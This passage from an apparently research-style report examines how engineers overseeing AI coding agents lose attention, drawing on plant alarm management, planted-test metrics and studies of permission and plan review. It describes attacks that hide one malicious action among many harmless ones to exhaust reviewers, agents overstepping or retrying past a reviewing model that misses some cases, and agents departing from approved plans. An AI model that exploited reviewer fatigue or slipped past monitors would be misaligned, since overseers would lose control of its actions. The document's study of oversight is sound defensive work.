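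The 64% to 72% is not a target for real use either. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, because the set was deliberately weighted towards hard cases. In ordinary work, where perhaps one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the safest share would surely be far lower. The formula also counts only how many requests the reviewer has seen, so it leaves out learned distrust, which should make a hundred harmless prompts do more damage than a hundred useful ones.

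Even for a fixed set of actions, a guard's precision depends on the reviewer's standard for what is safe. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe. A guard that escalated everything would have a precision of 64% by the cautious reviewer's standard and 30% by the pragmatic reviewer's.

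An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this for a capacity of 25. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the guard escalated 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. Escalating fewer routine actions delays such an attack but doesn't prevent it, since with 250 harmless actions it succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy.

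### Where the fatigue curve comes from

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from research on learning to defer, which studies when a system should decide a case itself and when it should pass the case to a person. Most of this work treats the person as equally reliable all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in a system called FALCON, which they present in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*.

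FALCON counts the cases it has sent to the person and uses that count, along with the case itself, to decide whether to send the next one to them. The simulated person warms up and then tires. In one test with 200 photos to classify, the person's accuracy starts at 70% to 90%, peaks within the first 5 to 20 cases they handle, and eventually falls to 40% to 50%. The person recovers only between sessions.

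FALCON was more accurate than four methods that assume a person's performance stays constant, however the work was divided. This is good evidence that accounting for a person's workload helps if people tire in roughly this way. It is not evidence that they do, because the researchers generated all the human answers from the same family of curves that they used to train the system.

The latest work, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), doesn't assume a curve for how a person's performance changes. Instead, it feeds the system a record of whether the person's recent answers were right, so the system can respond if they do badly in the morning or recover after lunch. The paper also gives some evidence that real performance drifts. It cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 71.7% in the late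 morning. It also identifies nine people in a collection of image labels who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. These nine cases don't show how common such large declines are.

Mou and colleagues also tested their system on simulated people, some of whom followed the accuracy curves of real annotators. The system made better use of them than one that ignored time.

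The method requires knowing whether the person was right, which is much harder to find out for approval prompts than for photos. If a reviewer sees 40 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is for a dangerous action, even approving everything would take about 15 weeks to produce three mistakes, and someone would still have to notice them.

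## How can the loss of attention be measured?

Process plants monitor their alarm systems with a few figures that software calculates from the alarm log. A team could calculate most of the same figures from its coding agents' logs. These figures would show how many requests reach an engineer and where they come from, but the team would need other methods to find out whether the engineer still reads them.

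### What plants monitor

The IChemE Safety Centre uses average alarm rates and stale alarms to describe a stable plant, and peak rates and time in flood to describe an upset. It uses the most frequent alarm sources and the mix of priorities to judge how well the plant has configured its alarms. Each of these measures has a counterpart for agents' requests to engineers.

| Plant figure | Counterpart for requests | What a bad value suggests |
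|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator | Requests per engineer-hour, over all agents | Too little time for other work |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | Most requests to one engineer in any ten minutes | Several agents stopping together |
| Share of time in flood | Share of time in which requests arrive faster than the engineer can handle them | Growing backlogs |
| Share of alarms from the ten most frequent sources | Share of requests from the ten most frequent commands or questions | A few missing rules or instructions |
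| Stale alarms | Requests still open after a working day | Forgotten agents or pointless requests |
| Shelved alarms, which the operator has temporarily hidden | Kinds of request the engineer has switched off | Fewer requests without less risk |
| Mix of priorities | Share of requests that carry a high-risk label | Labels that no longer help anyone choose |

Requests per engineer-hour is the number of requests that reach one engineer from all agents, divided by the hours that engineer spends supervising them. Requests per session can move in the opposite direction. Suppose an engineer runs one agent that makes six requests in two hours, then switches to running four agents at once that each make four requests in two hours. Requests per session fall from six to four, but requests per engineer-hour rise from three to eight. The total should exclude overnight runs with nobody present. The peak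 rate should be reported along with the average, because an average can hide floods like those in Hollifield's example.

The share of alarms that come from the most frequent sources is probably the most useful figure to copy, because it shows what to fix. VanCamp describes control systems in which ten sources out of many thousands produce about 80% of the alarms. A team calculating this share for an agent's requests has to group similar requests first. Otherwise a command that runs the same tests on a different file each time would count as hundreds of separate sources.

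VanCamp warns that stale alarms are hard to count because a log records when an alarm starts and ends, but not when it turns 24 hours old. Similarly, an average response time that covers only answered requests leaves out the ones still waiting, so a team should also check at regular intervals which requests are open.

All of these figures measure load. The IChemE Safety Centre treats poor figures for a stable plant as an immediate sign that operators will doubt their alarms and get into the habit of ignoring them. That prediction is reasonable, but an alarm count can't show whether it has come true. Two engineers who each get six requests an hour have the same load figure, even if one reads every request and the other clicks "approve" without reading.

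This limit also applies to other ways of estimating load. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose judging how busy a submarine's crew is from the boat's depth, the number of vessels nearby and how often the boat manoeuvres. The number of open sessions might similarly indicate how busy an engineer is. But the paper presents the link between such signals and the quality of human review as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

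### Planted tests

The most direct measure of attention is the share of planted tests that people catch. Each test replaces a routine request with a harmless one that looks dangerous. Anthropic did this with its 1,053 testers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls such tests canaries and considers a missed one direct evidence of degraded judgement.

One missed test is weak evidence of a decline, because most of Anthropic's testers missed theirs even early in a session. To detect a decline, a team has to compare the share of tests caught at different points in a session, for example after 5, 20 and 60 requests. The team should place each test at random and give every engineer the same number of requests, so that those who click through quickly don't account for most of the late tests.

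Interpreting the catch rate also requires the refusal rate for harmless requests, since an engineer who refuses everything catches every test without reading any. Suppose that over a session, engineers' refusal rate falls from 17% to 5% for dangerous requests but stays at 3% for harmless ones. They were nearly six times as likely to refuse a dangerous request as a harmless one, and are now less than twice as likely, so they have become much worse at telling the two apart. If the refusal rate for harmless requests had fallen by the same proportion, the engineers might just have become more willing to approve requests of either kind.

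Tests differ in difficulty too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%), but the rate ranged from 8% for one task to 75% for another. If the hardest tests came late in a session, the result would look like fatigue, so each test should come early for some engineers and late for others.

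A planted test doesn't show why someone missed it, and it covers only one kind of danger. If a team plants only commands that delete folders, it doesn't learn whether its engineers would notice a leaked password.

### Reading time and refusals

Response time is easy to log, but it combines the time a request waits with the time the engineer spends reading it. Meta (2022) separates the two in code review. "Time In Review" is how long a change waits for its reviewers, and "Eyeball Time" is how long they spend looking at it. Meta wanted to shorten the wait, and it tracked Eyeball Time to catch rubber-stamping, which would reduce it. Yu and colleagues had only the total time from opening to review, so they could not measure whether reviewers who responded later also spent less time reading.

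To separate waiting time from reading time, an agent's log needs to record when a request appeared, when the engineer opened it and when they answered. An engineer who answers half a second after opening a long command can't have read it. A long interval is weaker evidence that the engineer read the request, because they may have left it open while doing something else.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time grows with the complexity of what the agent is doing. This is better than looking at average review time, because experienced engineers may read faster for good reasons. They should still take longer over a 20-line script than over a one-word command. Someone who takes two seconds over both is probably not reading the script.

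In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be the time it took to fix the defect after finding it, so the result doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught more defects. People also spent 62.2% of their time without typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 42.5% when they missed it. Software that counted pauses in typing as inattention would therefore tend to rate people as less attentive on the tasks where they fixed the defect.

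Refusal rates are easy to collect, but a team should track them separately for each kind of request. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts. If plans fell from 10% to 5% of all requests, the combined refusal rate would drop from 6.6% to 4.8%, even if users rejected each kind as often as before.

A fall within one kind of request is more informative, but it could still mean that the agent's requests have improved. To find out, a second person could review a random sample of requests without seeing how the engineer answered. Such an audit works only for common faults, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 500 will more likely than not contain none.

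### Gaze and questionnaires

An eye tracker can show that an engineer never looked at a request, which a log of clicks can't do. It provides much weaker evidence that someone understood what they looked at. Dissanayake and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Across all participants, people made fewer fixations per minute in tasks where they fixed the silent defect. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other made more fixations per minute in the task they got right. The overall difference is therefore little evidence about attention. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish fixed from missed defects either.

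In *Using Eye-tracking to Acknowledge Attended Alarms*, Herdt (2021) tested a feature that toned down an alarm in a simulated chemical plant when a participant's gaze suggested they had anticipated it. The 24 participants liked the feature, but it did not improve their performance on a second task. In many trials, they neither triggered the feature with their gaze nor predicted an alarm. Herdt takes this as a sign that they gave the alarms little attention, which is the kind of neglect that gaze is best suited to detecting.

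The NASA-TLX is a standard workload questionnaire. People rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, the effort and frustration it involved, and how well they did. It can detect strain that doesn't show in people's output, such as the stress of the interrupted participants in the study by Mark and colleagues. But it can't detect that an engineer has stopped reading, because clicking "approve" takes little effort. A drop in workload scores is therefore a bad sign if the catch rate also falls.

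Asking engineers how confident they are doesn't help. Dissanayake's participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a silent defect and gave a rating. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they fixed. Some of that difference may be hindsight, since finding a mistake makes people feel thorough.

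### Resumption time and later defects

Resumption time measures how much interruptions disrupt work, even for an engineer who reads every request carefully. A team can log the time from an engineer's answer to the next edit in the interrupted task. That time means little without a comparison with undisturbed work, which the field studies lacked. To allow this comparison, software could delay a random half of the non-urgent requests by 15 minutes. The team would then compare what engineers did after a request appeared with what they did when one was due but delayed.

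Later defects matter most and take longest to appear. A team can trace a bug or an outage back to the request that somebody approved. Many careless approvals never lead to a visible defect, though, and a better agent will cause fewer defects even if nobody reads its requests.

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that Wink's recovery rate covers only the 15 steps after a nudge, and that the outcome of the whole task needs separate measurement. The same applies when an engineer answers an agent's question, because the answer can get the agent moving again but send it in the wrong direction.

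Combining several measures into one score can also mislead. Conklin and colleagues propose measuring "catch-rate-per-unit-capacity". Suppose a team takes capacity to mean the minutes an engineer spends on requests. An engineer who reads requests for 20 minutes a day and catches 90% of the tests scores 4.5 percentage points per minute. One who clicks through requests for two minutes and catches 13.6% scores higher, at 6.8. They also list the miss rate, which would expose the problem.

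### Fewer corrections and more approvals

The figures that teams already have are the hardest to interpret. The number of engineer corrections depends on both the agent and the engineer:

corrections = agent's mistakes × share that the engineer notices and corrects

Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes a day and the engineer corrects five. If corrections fall to three, the agent may be making only six mistakes, with the engineer still correcting half. Or the agent may still be making ten, with the engineer correcting only 30% and missing seven instead of five.

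Nanda and colleagues use engineer interventions to measure how much oversight the agent requires, but counting interventions measures only how much oversight engineers provided. Interventions fell in Wink's A/B test, probably at least partly because the agent improved, since failed tool calls fell too. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on staff members' hardest tasks doubled in the same months that interventions per session fell. In both cases, engineers may also have been noticing a smaller share of the mistakes.

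A rising approval rate is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the agent has earned more trust or that the reviewer is looking less. Planted tests help because they don't change as the agent improves. But an engineer who correctly concludes that an agent has become safer may sensibly read less, and will then catch fewer tests. A lower catch rate shows that the engineer has become a weaker safeguard. How much that matters depends on how often real dangers still occur and how much damage they would do.

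Misread approvals could also make the agent worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Approval rates would then rise further while the requests became harder to judge. They describe this as a potential feedback loop and don't show that it has happened.

### An experiment to separate the causes

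Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the requests while keeping the agent the same. They should assign each engineer, rather than each session, to a condition at random. An engineer who learns on Monday to click through useless prompts will bring that habit to Tuesday's session even if the condition changes, so randomising sessions would hide the effect. Habits may also spread between colleagues who share agents and settings. Meta's tools for testing code-review features can randomise whole clusters of users, which would reduce this problem but require more people.

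Researchers have to vary the number of requests independently of their precision, the share that need a response. They could prepare some requests that need a response and some that don't, and mix them in different proportions. Lowering a monitor's threshold wouldn't work, because it usually adds requests and reduces their precision at the same time. Three rates (4, 12 and 24 requests an hour) and two levels of precision (10% and 50%) would give six conditions. If each request took three minutes, the requests would take 12, 36 or 72 minutes of every hour, so the highest rate is deliberately more than anyone can handle. Engineers would need several agents to receive requests at that rate.

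After a few weeks, the researchers would start a recovery period. In its first week, every engineer would get four requests an hour at the same precision as before. In its second week, precision would be 50% for everyone. The explanations predict different changes in the catch rate:

| Explanation | During the main period | When the rate drops | When precision rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Falls at the highest rate, at either precision | Recovers at once | No further change |
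| Habituation | Falls as requests accumulate, at either precision | Recovers at least partly | No further change |
| Learned distrust | Falls at low precision, even at four requests an hour | Stays low | Recovers as engineers learn that requests matter |

Real results will be less clear, because the causes can act together. The effect of interruption would appear separately, as time lost after each answer.

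The researchers should publish their main outcome and planned analysis before they start. Seven measures in six conditions give 42 results to compare with a baseline, and at the usual 5% threshold about two of them would look significant by chance alone. The catch rate at the end of the main period is the natural main outcome, with the other measures as support.

### How many engineers it would take

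Suppose the experiment has to detect a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, which is about what Anthropic reported. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% risk of a false positive. The standard formula for the number of tests in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With the numbers filled in, this is

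7.84 × (0.1411 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0144 = 102.7

So each group needs 103 independent tests, of which engineers would catch about 18 in one group and five in the other. Detecting a smaller fall in the catch rate, to only 11%, would take about 520 tests in each group.

An experiment with six groups of 103 needs 618 engineers, each tested once. If researchers only want to know whether low precision reduces the catch rate, they can combine the three request rates and test 206 engineers in total. Testing whether low precision reduces the catch rate more at a high request rate than at a low one would take about twice as many engineers per group as a simple comparison, for a difference of the same size, because it involves four uncertain catch rates instead of two.

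It is tempting to recruit fewer people and test each of them several times. But five tests on one engineer are not five independent tests. A careful reader tends to catch most of them, and someone who clicks by reflex tends to miss most of them. If each person gets *m* tests, the total number of tests has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *ρ* is the correlation between one person's results. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the person always gets the same result. Suppose it is 0.3. With five tests each, the factor is 2.2, so each group needs 227 tests, or 46 engineers. Dividing 103 by five would have suggested 21. With 20 tests each, a group would still need 35 engineers, because the extra tests mostly reveal more about the same people.

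Repeated tests can also distort the comparison between groups. If each engineer supervises agents for 20 hours a week and gets one test a week, the test would be one request in 80 at the lowest request rate and one in 480 at the highest. Engineers with few requests would find danger in a larger share of them, which could make them more careful. This doesn't affect each person's first test, so the researchers could leave some engineers untested until the recovery period.

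### Side effects and ethics

Planted tests can change the attention they are supposed to measure. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, a failure plausibly makes people more alert for a short time, so an engineer who has just caught a test may do unusually well on the next one.

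Feedback may have a longer effect. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first three tasks. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

Frequent tests also make dangerous requests seem more common than they are in ordinary work. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous and a team makes one request in 50 a test, engineers see apparently dangerous requests about 20 times as often. Those who notice the tests have more reason to read carefully, so the measured catch rate would be higher than in ordinary work.

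Keeping quiet about a test can do harm too. An engineer who refuses a command to wipe a production database and hears nothing more may spend the afternoon investigating an incident that never happened. The researchers should immediately tell the engineer it was a test, even if that spoils later tests. All participants should agree to unannounced tests in advance and should get a full explanation afterwards.

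Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. An engineer whose bonus depended on catching tests might refuse every unusual command or learn to recognise the tests.

The safest arrangement is to give managers only group figures and delete individual results after the analysis. This conflicts with another proposal by Mitchell and colleagues, that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the person who missed it. Such a rule would also be hard to run, because at the early catch rate in Anthropic's experiment it would send about five out of six people on a break soon after they started.

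## Which control-room remedies carry over to AI agents?

Once engineers know which of a plant's alarms cause trouble, they can remove some, stop others from repeating, hide some temporarily, or sort the rest by urgency. Most of these remedies have counterparts for coding agents, and researchers have tested several of them on people.

### How plants cut down their alarms

Rationalisation comes first. Suppose a pump has one alarm for "motor stopped" and another for "low flow", and the right response to both is to start the spare pump. The review team removes one alarm and sets a priority for the other. Dunn and Sands base that priority on the consequence the operator can prevent. If an automatic trip would shut the unit down before a tank could overflow, the alarm before the trip can only prevent a shutdown, so the team should rank it by the consequences of a shutdown, not a spill. In some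 reviews, teams have changed 80% of the priorities, mostly lowering them.

Deadbands and delays deal with alarms that repeat. A tank alarm set at 80% full, with a deadband of one percentage point, switches on at 80% but clears only at 79%, so ripples on the surface don't set it off repeatedly. An off-delay keeps the alarm on for a fixed time after the level has dropped. According to Dunn and Sands, an off-delay of 60 seconds turns a cluster of chattering alarms into one. An on-delay holds an alarm back until the condition has lasted for a set time, such as five seconds. This removes fleeting alarms, but the operator also hears about real problems five seconds later.

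Shelving lets an operator hide an alarm temporarily. If a faulty sensor keeps setting off an alarm and a technician is coming in the afternoon, the operator might shelve the alarm for four hours, after which the system brings it back. Dunn and Sands want plants to review the most-shelved alarms regularly, because operators can misuse the feature. Alarms that staff take out of service do not return automatically and can stay hidden for years.

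Suppression by plant state changes the alarms to match what the equipment is supposed to be doing. Alford, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Applying alarm management*, give the example of a tank of purified water that normally runs at 70°C and heats to 85°C every night to sanitise the system:

| State of the tank | Low-temperature alarm | High-temperature alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Offline or warming up | Off | Off |
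| Holding at 70°C | Below 65°C | Above 75°C |
| Heating to 85°C | Below 65°C | Off |
| Holding at 85°C | Below 80°C | Above 95°C |
| Cooling to 70°C | Below 65°C | Off |

With fixed limits, this tank would trigger a high-temperature alarm every night during normal operation. State-based logic can also hide the alarms that inevitably follow a compressor trip. Alford and colleagues note that floods can remain after ordinary rationalisation, because one event can set off many valid alarms. They still recommend rationalising first, because state-based logic is expensive to build and makes the alarm system more complex.

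Grouping alarms by priority helps operators find the urgent ones but doesn't reduce the number of alarms. It works only if few alarms are urgent, so the guides recommend rating only 5% as high priority. In the Louisiana experiments, grouping helped students more than professionals. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) compared prioritised and unprioritised alarms with 92 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant, but they have so far reported only participants' ratings of the tools, not how well participants handled the events.

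### Fewer alarms, but the same amount of flaring

An experiment at a Canadian ethylene plant shows that reducing the number of alarms does not necessarily improve the outcome. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes how eleven of the plant's operators dealt with a tripped refrigeration compressor in a detailed simulator. While isolating the plant, they also had to discover that a valve shown as closed on their screen was still open.

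The researchers tested two remedies, separately and together. State-based alarms cut the number of alarms from about 250 to about five. A program called safe park carried out most of the routine steps, which cut the operator's moves from about 120 to about eight. After each run, the operators rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. The researchers also added up the gas the plant flared between the first alarm and the moment the operator found the open valve.

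Automation and a shorter alarm list both lowered perceived workload. Automation also reduced flaring, but operators flared about as much with five alarms as with 250, probably because they still had about 120 moves to make.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of the alarms on flaring. The comparison may also favour automation, because the operators knew safe park from their own plant, while the five-alarm design was new to them. They had also been warned that a valve would fail, so they had a reason to look for it even during a flood. A short alarm list might help more when nobody expects a second fault.

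The journal version, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Simonson, Keebler and colleagues, 2022), describes a larger design, with three levels of alarm management and six scenarios instead of four. Its overall statistical test found that both remedies affected workload and performance combined. The paper lists lower workload as the only benefit of smart alarms, and both lower workload and better performance as benefits of automation.

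In a nuclear study with similar results, *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), O'Hara, Brown and colleagues tested six two-person crews with eight alarm designs that differed in display, alarm reduction and suppression. Every crew detected and handled the disturbances, and the designs had few significant effects on the plant or the crews' performance. O'Hara and colleagues think the crews compensated by gathering information in other ways. The operators' opinions varied more between designs than their performance did.

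*From alarm floods to highly protected status*, by Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, reports that a chemical plant in Texas reduced downtime and improved safety after overhauling its alarms. Operators there had been missing alarms, so the overhaul plausibly helped, but one plant's experience can't show how much of the gain came from it.

A software team that halves its approval prompts may therefore make its engineers' work more pleasant without stopping any additional harmful actions. In the ethylene plant, the larger benefit came from having software do the routine work. The most direct counterpart for coding agents is to let the agent respond to a problem before anyone asks the engineer.

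### Letting the agent try again first

Claude Code's auto mode already works this way, calling in the user only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. With each block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. If no user is present at the limit, the program stops. Wink's invisible nudges also go to the agent first, but Wink has no limit after which it calls in the user.

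The count works much like an on-delay, because a single block doesn't interrupt the engineer but a persistent problem raises a request. It should also make the requests more precise. The reviewing model blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so if its errors were independent, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 false blocks. But the errors probably cluster, since an agent that needs an unusual but legitimate command may try it three times and be blocked each time.

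The delay gives an agent more chances to do something dangerous. The model missed 17% of the real cases in which an agent overstepped. If an agent made three separate attempts at something dangerous, each with a 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 43%. If an engineer were asked at the first block and always refused, the risk would stay at 17%. The 43% is probably too high, because similar attempts tend to get the same verdict and the agent usually takes a safer route after a block. Still, the added risk is a good reason to send the most damaging kinds of action straight to a person. Users can do this because, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, any rule telling Claude Code to ask still produces a prompt in auto mode.

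Asking sooner might not be very disruptive. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions contained a block at Gusto, one of the companies that use auto mode. If every block led to a request, about nine in ten sessions there would be unaffected. Anthropic doesn't compare its thresholds of three and 20 with lower ones, so it's unclear whether they are good choices.

Auto mode also has a counterpart to suppression by plant state. Its reviewing model checks whether code is going to a public or private destination, and whether a project has unsaved changes that a command could destroy. Whether a command passes therefore depends on the situation, just as whether the water tank's temperature triggers an alarm depends on the state of the plant.

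### Approving a plan instead of each step

An engineer can also approve a plan once and let the agent carry it out. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that several tool calls may carry out one decision the user has already approved, so a new call needs no new approval if it stays within that decision.

If engineers skim the plan, this only moves the problem. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners. Six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or passing them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the code later. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

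Felder and colleagues then built a tool that marks a plan's assumptions and decisions and lets the reviewer comment on each. Sixteen developers reviewed one plan with it and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With the tool, they asked for tests or evidence 20 times, compared with six in plan mode, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times, compared with seven. But reviewing and revising took 18.0 minutes on average, up from 8.2, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Eighteen minutes equals six of the three-minute requests in the earlier example, so a careful plan review saves time only if it replaces many interruptions or prevents a mistake that would take long to fix.

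The developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out the structured plan without further changes, although they did no better on a comprehension quiz. Some of that willingness may be justified, since they had corrected more of the plan. The plan's clear organisation may also have given them false confidence.

Agents don't always follow an approved plan. In implementing the plans, they kept 31 of 33 commitments that reviewers had added with the new tool, and 11 of 18 from the ordinary plans. Every agent passed all the tests of the required behaviour, including one that left out the planned web and mobile changes and 16 that had worked without a plan, so the tests can't show whether reviewing plans led to better code.

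*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory system in which a scientist approves a whole series of experiments by signing off the samples the agent may use, the goal, the method and a budget. The agent then runs without further approvals, while software checks every submission against those limits. Coding work is harder to limit this way because an agent often finds out only midway which files it has to change.

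### Standing permissions with limits

Clicking "always allow" removes repeated prompts, but it can cover far more than the user intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called ConLeash that offers narrower choices. If an agent tries to search for prices in a sales folder, the user can allow searches in that folder from then on. A search elsewhere produces a new prompt. For each action, ConLeash checks where data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action changes.

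Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary permission screen. They granted a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary screen, and 41.9% of the agent's actions then passed without a prompt. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash.

The narrower options limit what a careless click permits, but they may not have made people more careful. Before the study, 13 of the 16 people said they used "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and they may have used the narrower options for the same reason.

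Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions with 1,435 actions and counted 291 that went beyond what the user had previously allowed. ConLeash detected 278 of them, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked six. The comparison favours ConLeash because auto mode looks for dangerous actions, not for actions outside an earlier permission. The replay also suggests that ConLeash would still ask often, since 291 such actions in 50 sessions would mean nearly six prompts per session. Many of those actions were probably harmless.

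Unlike shelving, these permissions don't expire. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ConLeash can't express a rule such as "allow for today". According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, current products have a similar weakness because users keep adding permissions and nothing systematically removes them. A software team could review its engineers' standing permissions, just as a plant can review its most-shelved alarms.

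### Rules that users write in advance

Rationalisation settles most questions before an alarm sounds. Yan's experiment let people do the same for an assistant, but they mostly chose "ask", which left the decisions for later. Almost half (16 of 35) chose it for every rule.

Those later decisions went badly, with people personally approving 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that got through. They refused only a third of the unrequested actions that "ask" rules sent back to them, whereas "allow" and "never" rules together blocked 31 of the 46 they covered (67%). This suggests that writing rules achieves little if most of them only postpone the decision. It doesn't prove that deciding in advance works better, because people who write "never" may be more cautious in general.

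A plant's review team must justify every alarm it keeps, but Yan's participants worked alone and could choose "ask" without giving a reason. A team of engineers that had to justify each "ask" rule might well write fewer of them, though nobody has tested this.

### Prompts that show the consequences

When a request reaches a person, its content makes a large difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, from November 2026, 80 participants each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one, the user had allowed an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the attached file contained raw invoice data. The recipient and file name looked fine, so the problem was visible only to someone who knew how the agent had made the file.

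| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from the summary could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more.

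The best prompt took twice as long to answer as the plain one and led people to refuse more harmless requests. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends heavily on the share of requests that are unsafe. If the same approval rates held in ordinary work, with one unsafe request in 1,000, then for every 3,200 requests, people shown the best prompt would stop about one more unsafe request and refuse nearly 190 more harmless ones. If a filter first raised the unsafe share to 17%, then for every 100 requests they would stop about five more unsafe ones and refuse about five more harmless ones. Detailed prompts therefore make most sense after a filter has removed the routine requests.

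Shorter messages can work better when the recipient already knows the context. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 people watched over four simulated drones while a voice assistant warned them of problems. One version of the assistant announced each problem in full. The other left out details they already knew from a briefing and used the time saved to mention other problems. People detected more problems with the second version and reported no greater mental demand. An engineer who is following an agent's work could also manage with a short prompt, but one who returns after an hour needs the background.

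### Asking several questions at once

Batching reduces the number of interruptions without removing any questions. The database question in the earlier example took three minutes, but only 40 seconds of that was spent reading and answering it. Six such questions would take 18 minutes if they came separately, but a little over six minutes if they came together, because the engineer would break off and resume only once. The saving is smaller if the questions come from different agents, because the engineer has to recall a different task for each.

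Batching also delays some questions, and the agent can either stop until the batch goes out or guess and risk redoing the work. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) divides the questions by how much depends on them. If a plan leaves an important choice open, the agent asks before starting any work that relies on it. It reviews its smaller adjustments and the limits of its results before it reports back, for example after ten tool calls or five minutes of work. Plants separate alarms from alerts in a similar way.

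The time saved is easy to calculate, but the effect on attention is uncertain. Someone who sees six questions side by side may notice that two of the answers conflict, or may approve all six with one click, especially if the first few are harmless.

### Engineers who lose track of the agent

All of these remedies keep some events from the engineer. This creates a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Machines take over the routine work and leave people with the hardest cases, but also take away the practice people need to handle them.

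When Claude Code escalates after repeated blocks, for example, an engineer first alerted at the twentieth block has to make sense of the session without having seen the previous 19. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* adds that people can't judge how far to trust a safeguard, or recognise its false alarms, if they never see it.

This is a strong reason to show engineers the corrections, but a weak reason to interrupt them for each one. The separate list of alerts that plant operators can read when they have time is a suitable model. A similar list of an agent's blocked or corrected actions would give the engineer some of the missing history when the agent finally makes a request.

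The loss of practice is harder to fix, but approval prompts provide poor practice anyway, because clicking "approve" forty times a day doesn't teach anyone how to diagnose a failed session. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who work out a task's requirements with the agent before the agent starts. This seems more likely to maintain an engineer's understanding, because the engineer has to think about the design.

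The ethylene experiment also counts against the idea that automation must leave people less able to cope. With safe park doing the routine steps, operators flared less gas before they found the open valve. But these operators had regular simulator training, they knew a fault was coming, and each scenario lasted 45 minutes at most. The result shows automation can help well-practised people during an upset, but it isn't evidence about engineers who supervise agents for years and rarely fix anything themselves.

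Amazu and colleagues cite earlier research in which intermediate levels of automation helped operators stay aware of what was happening. For coding agents, that could mean letting software handle loops and failed tool calls while the engineer still makes design decisions.

### Rare requests and rare dangers

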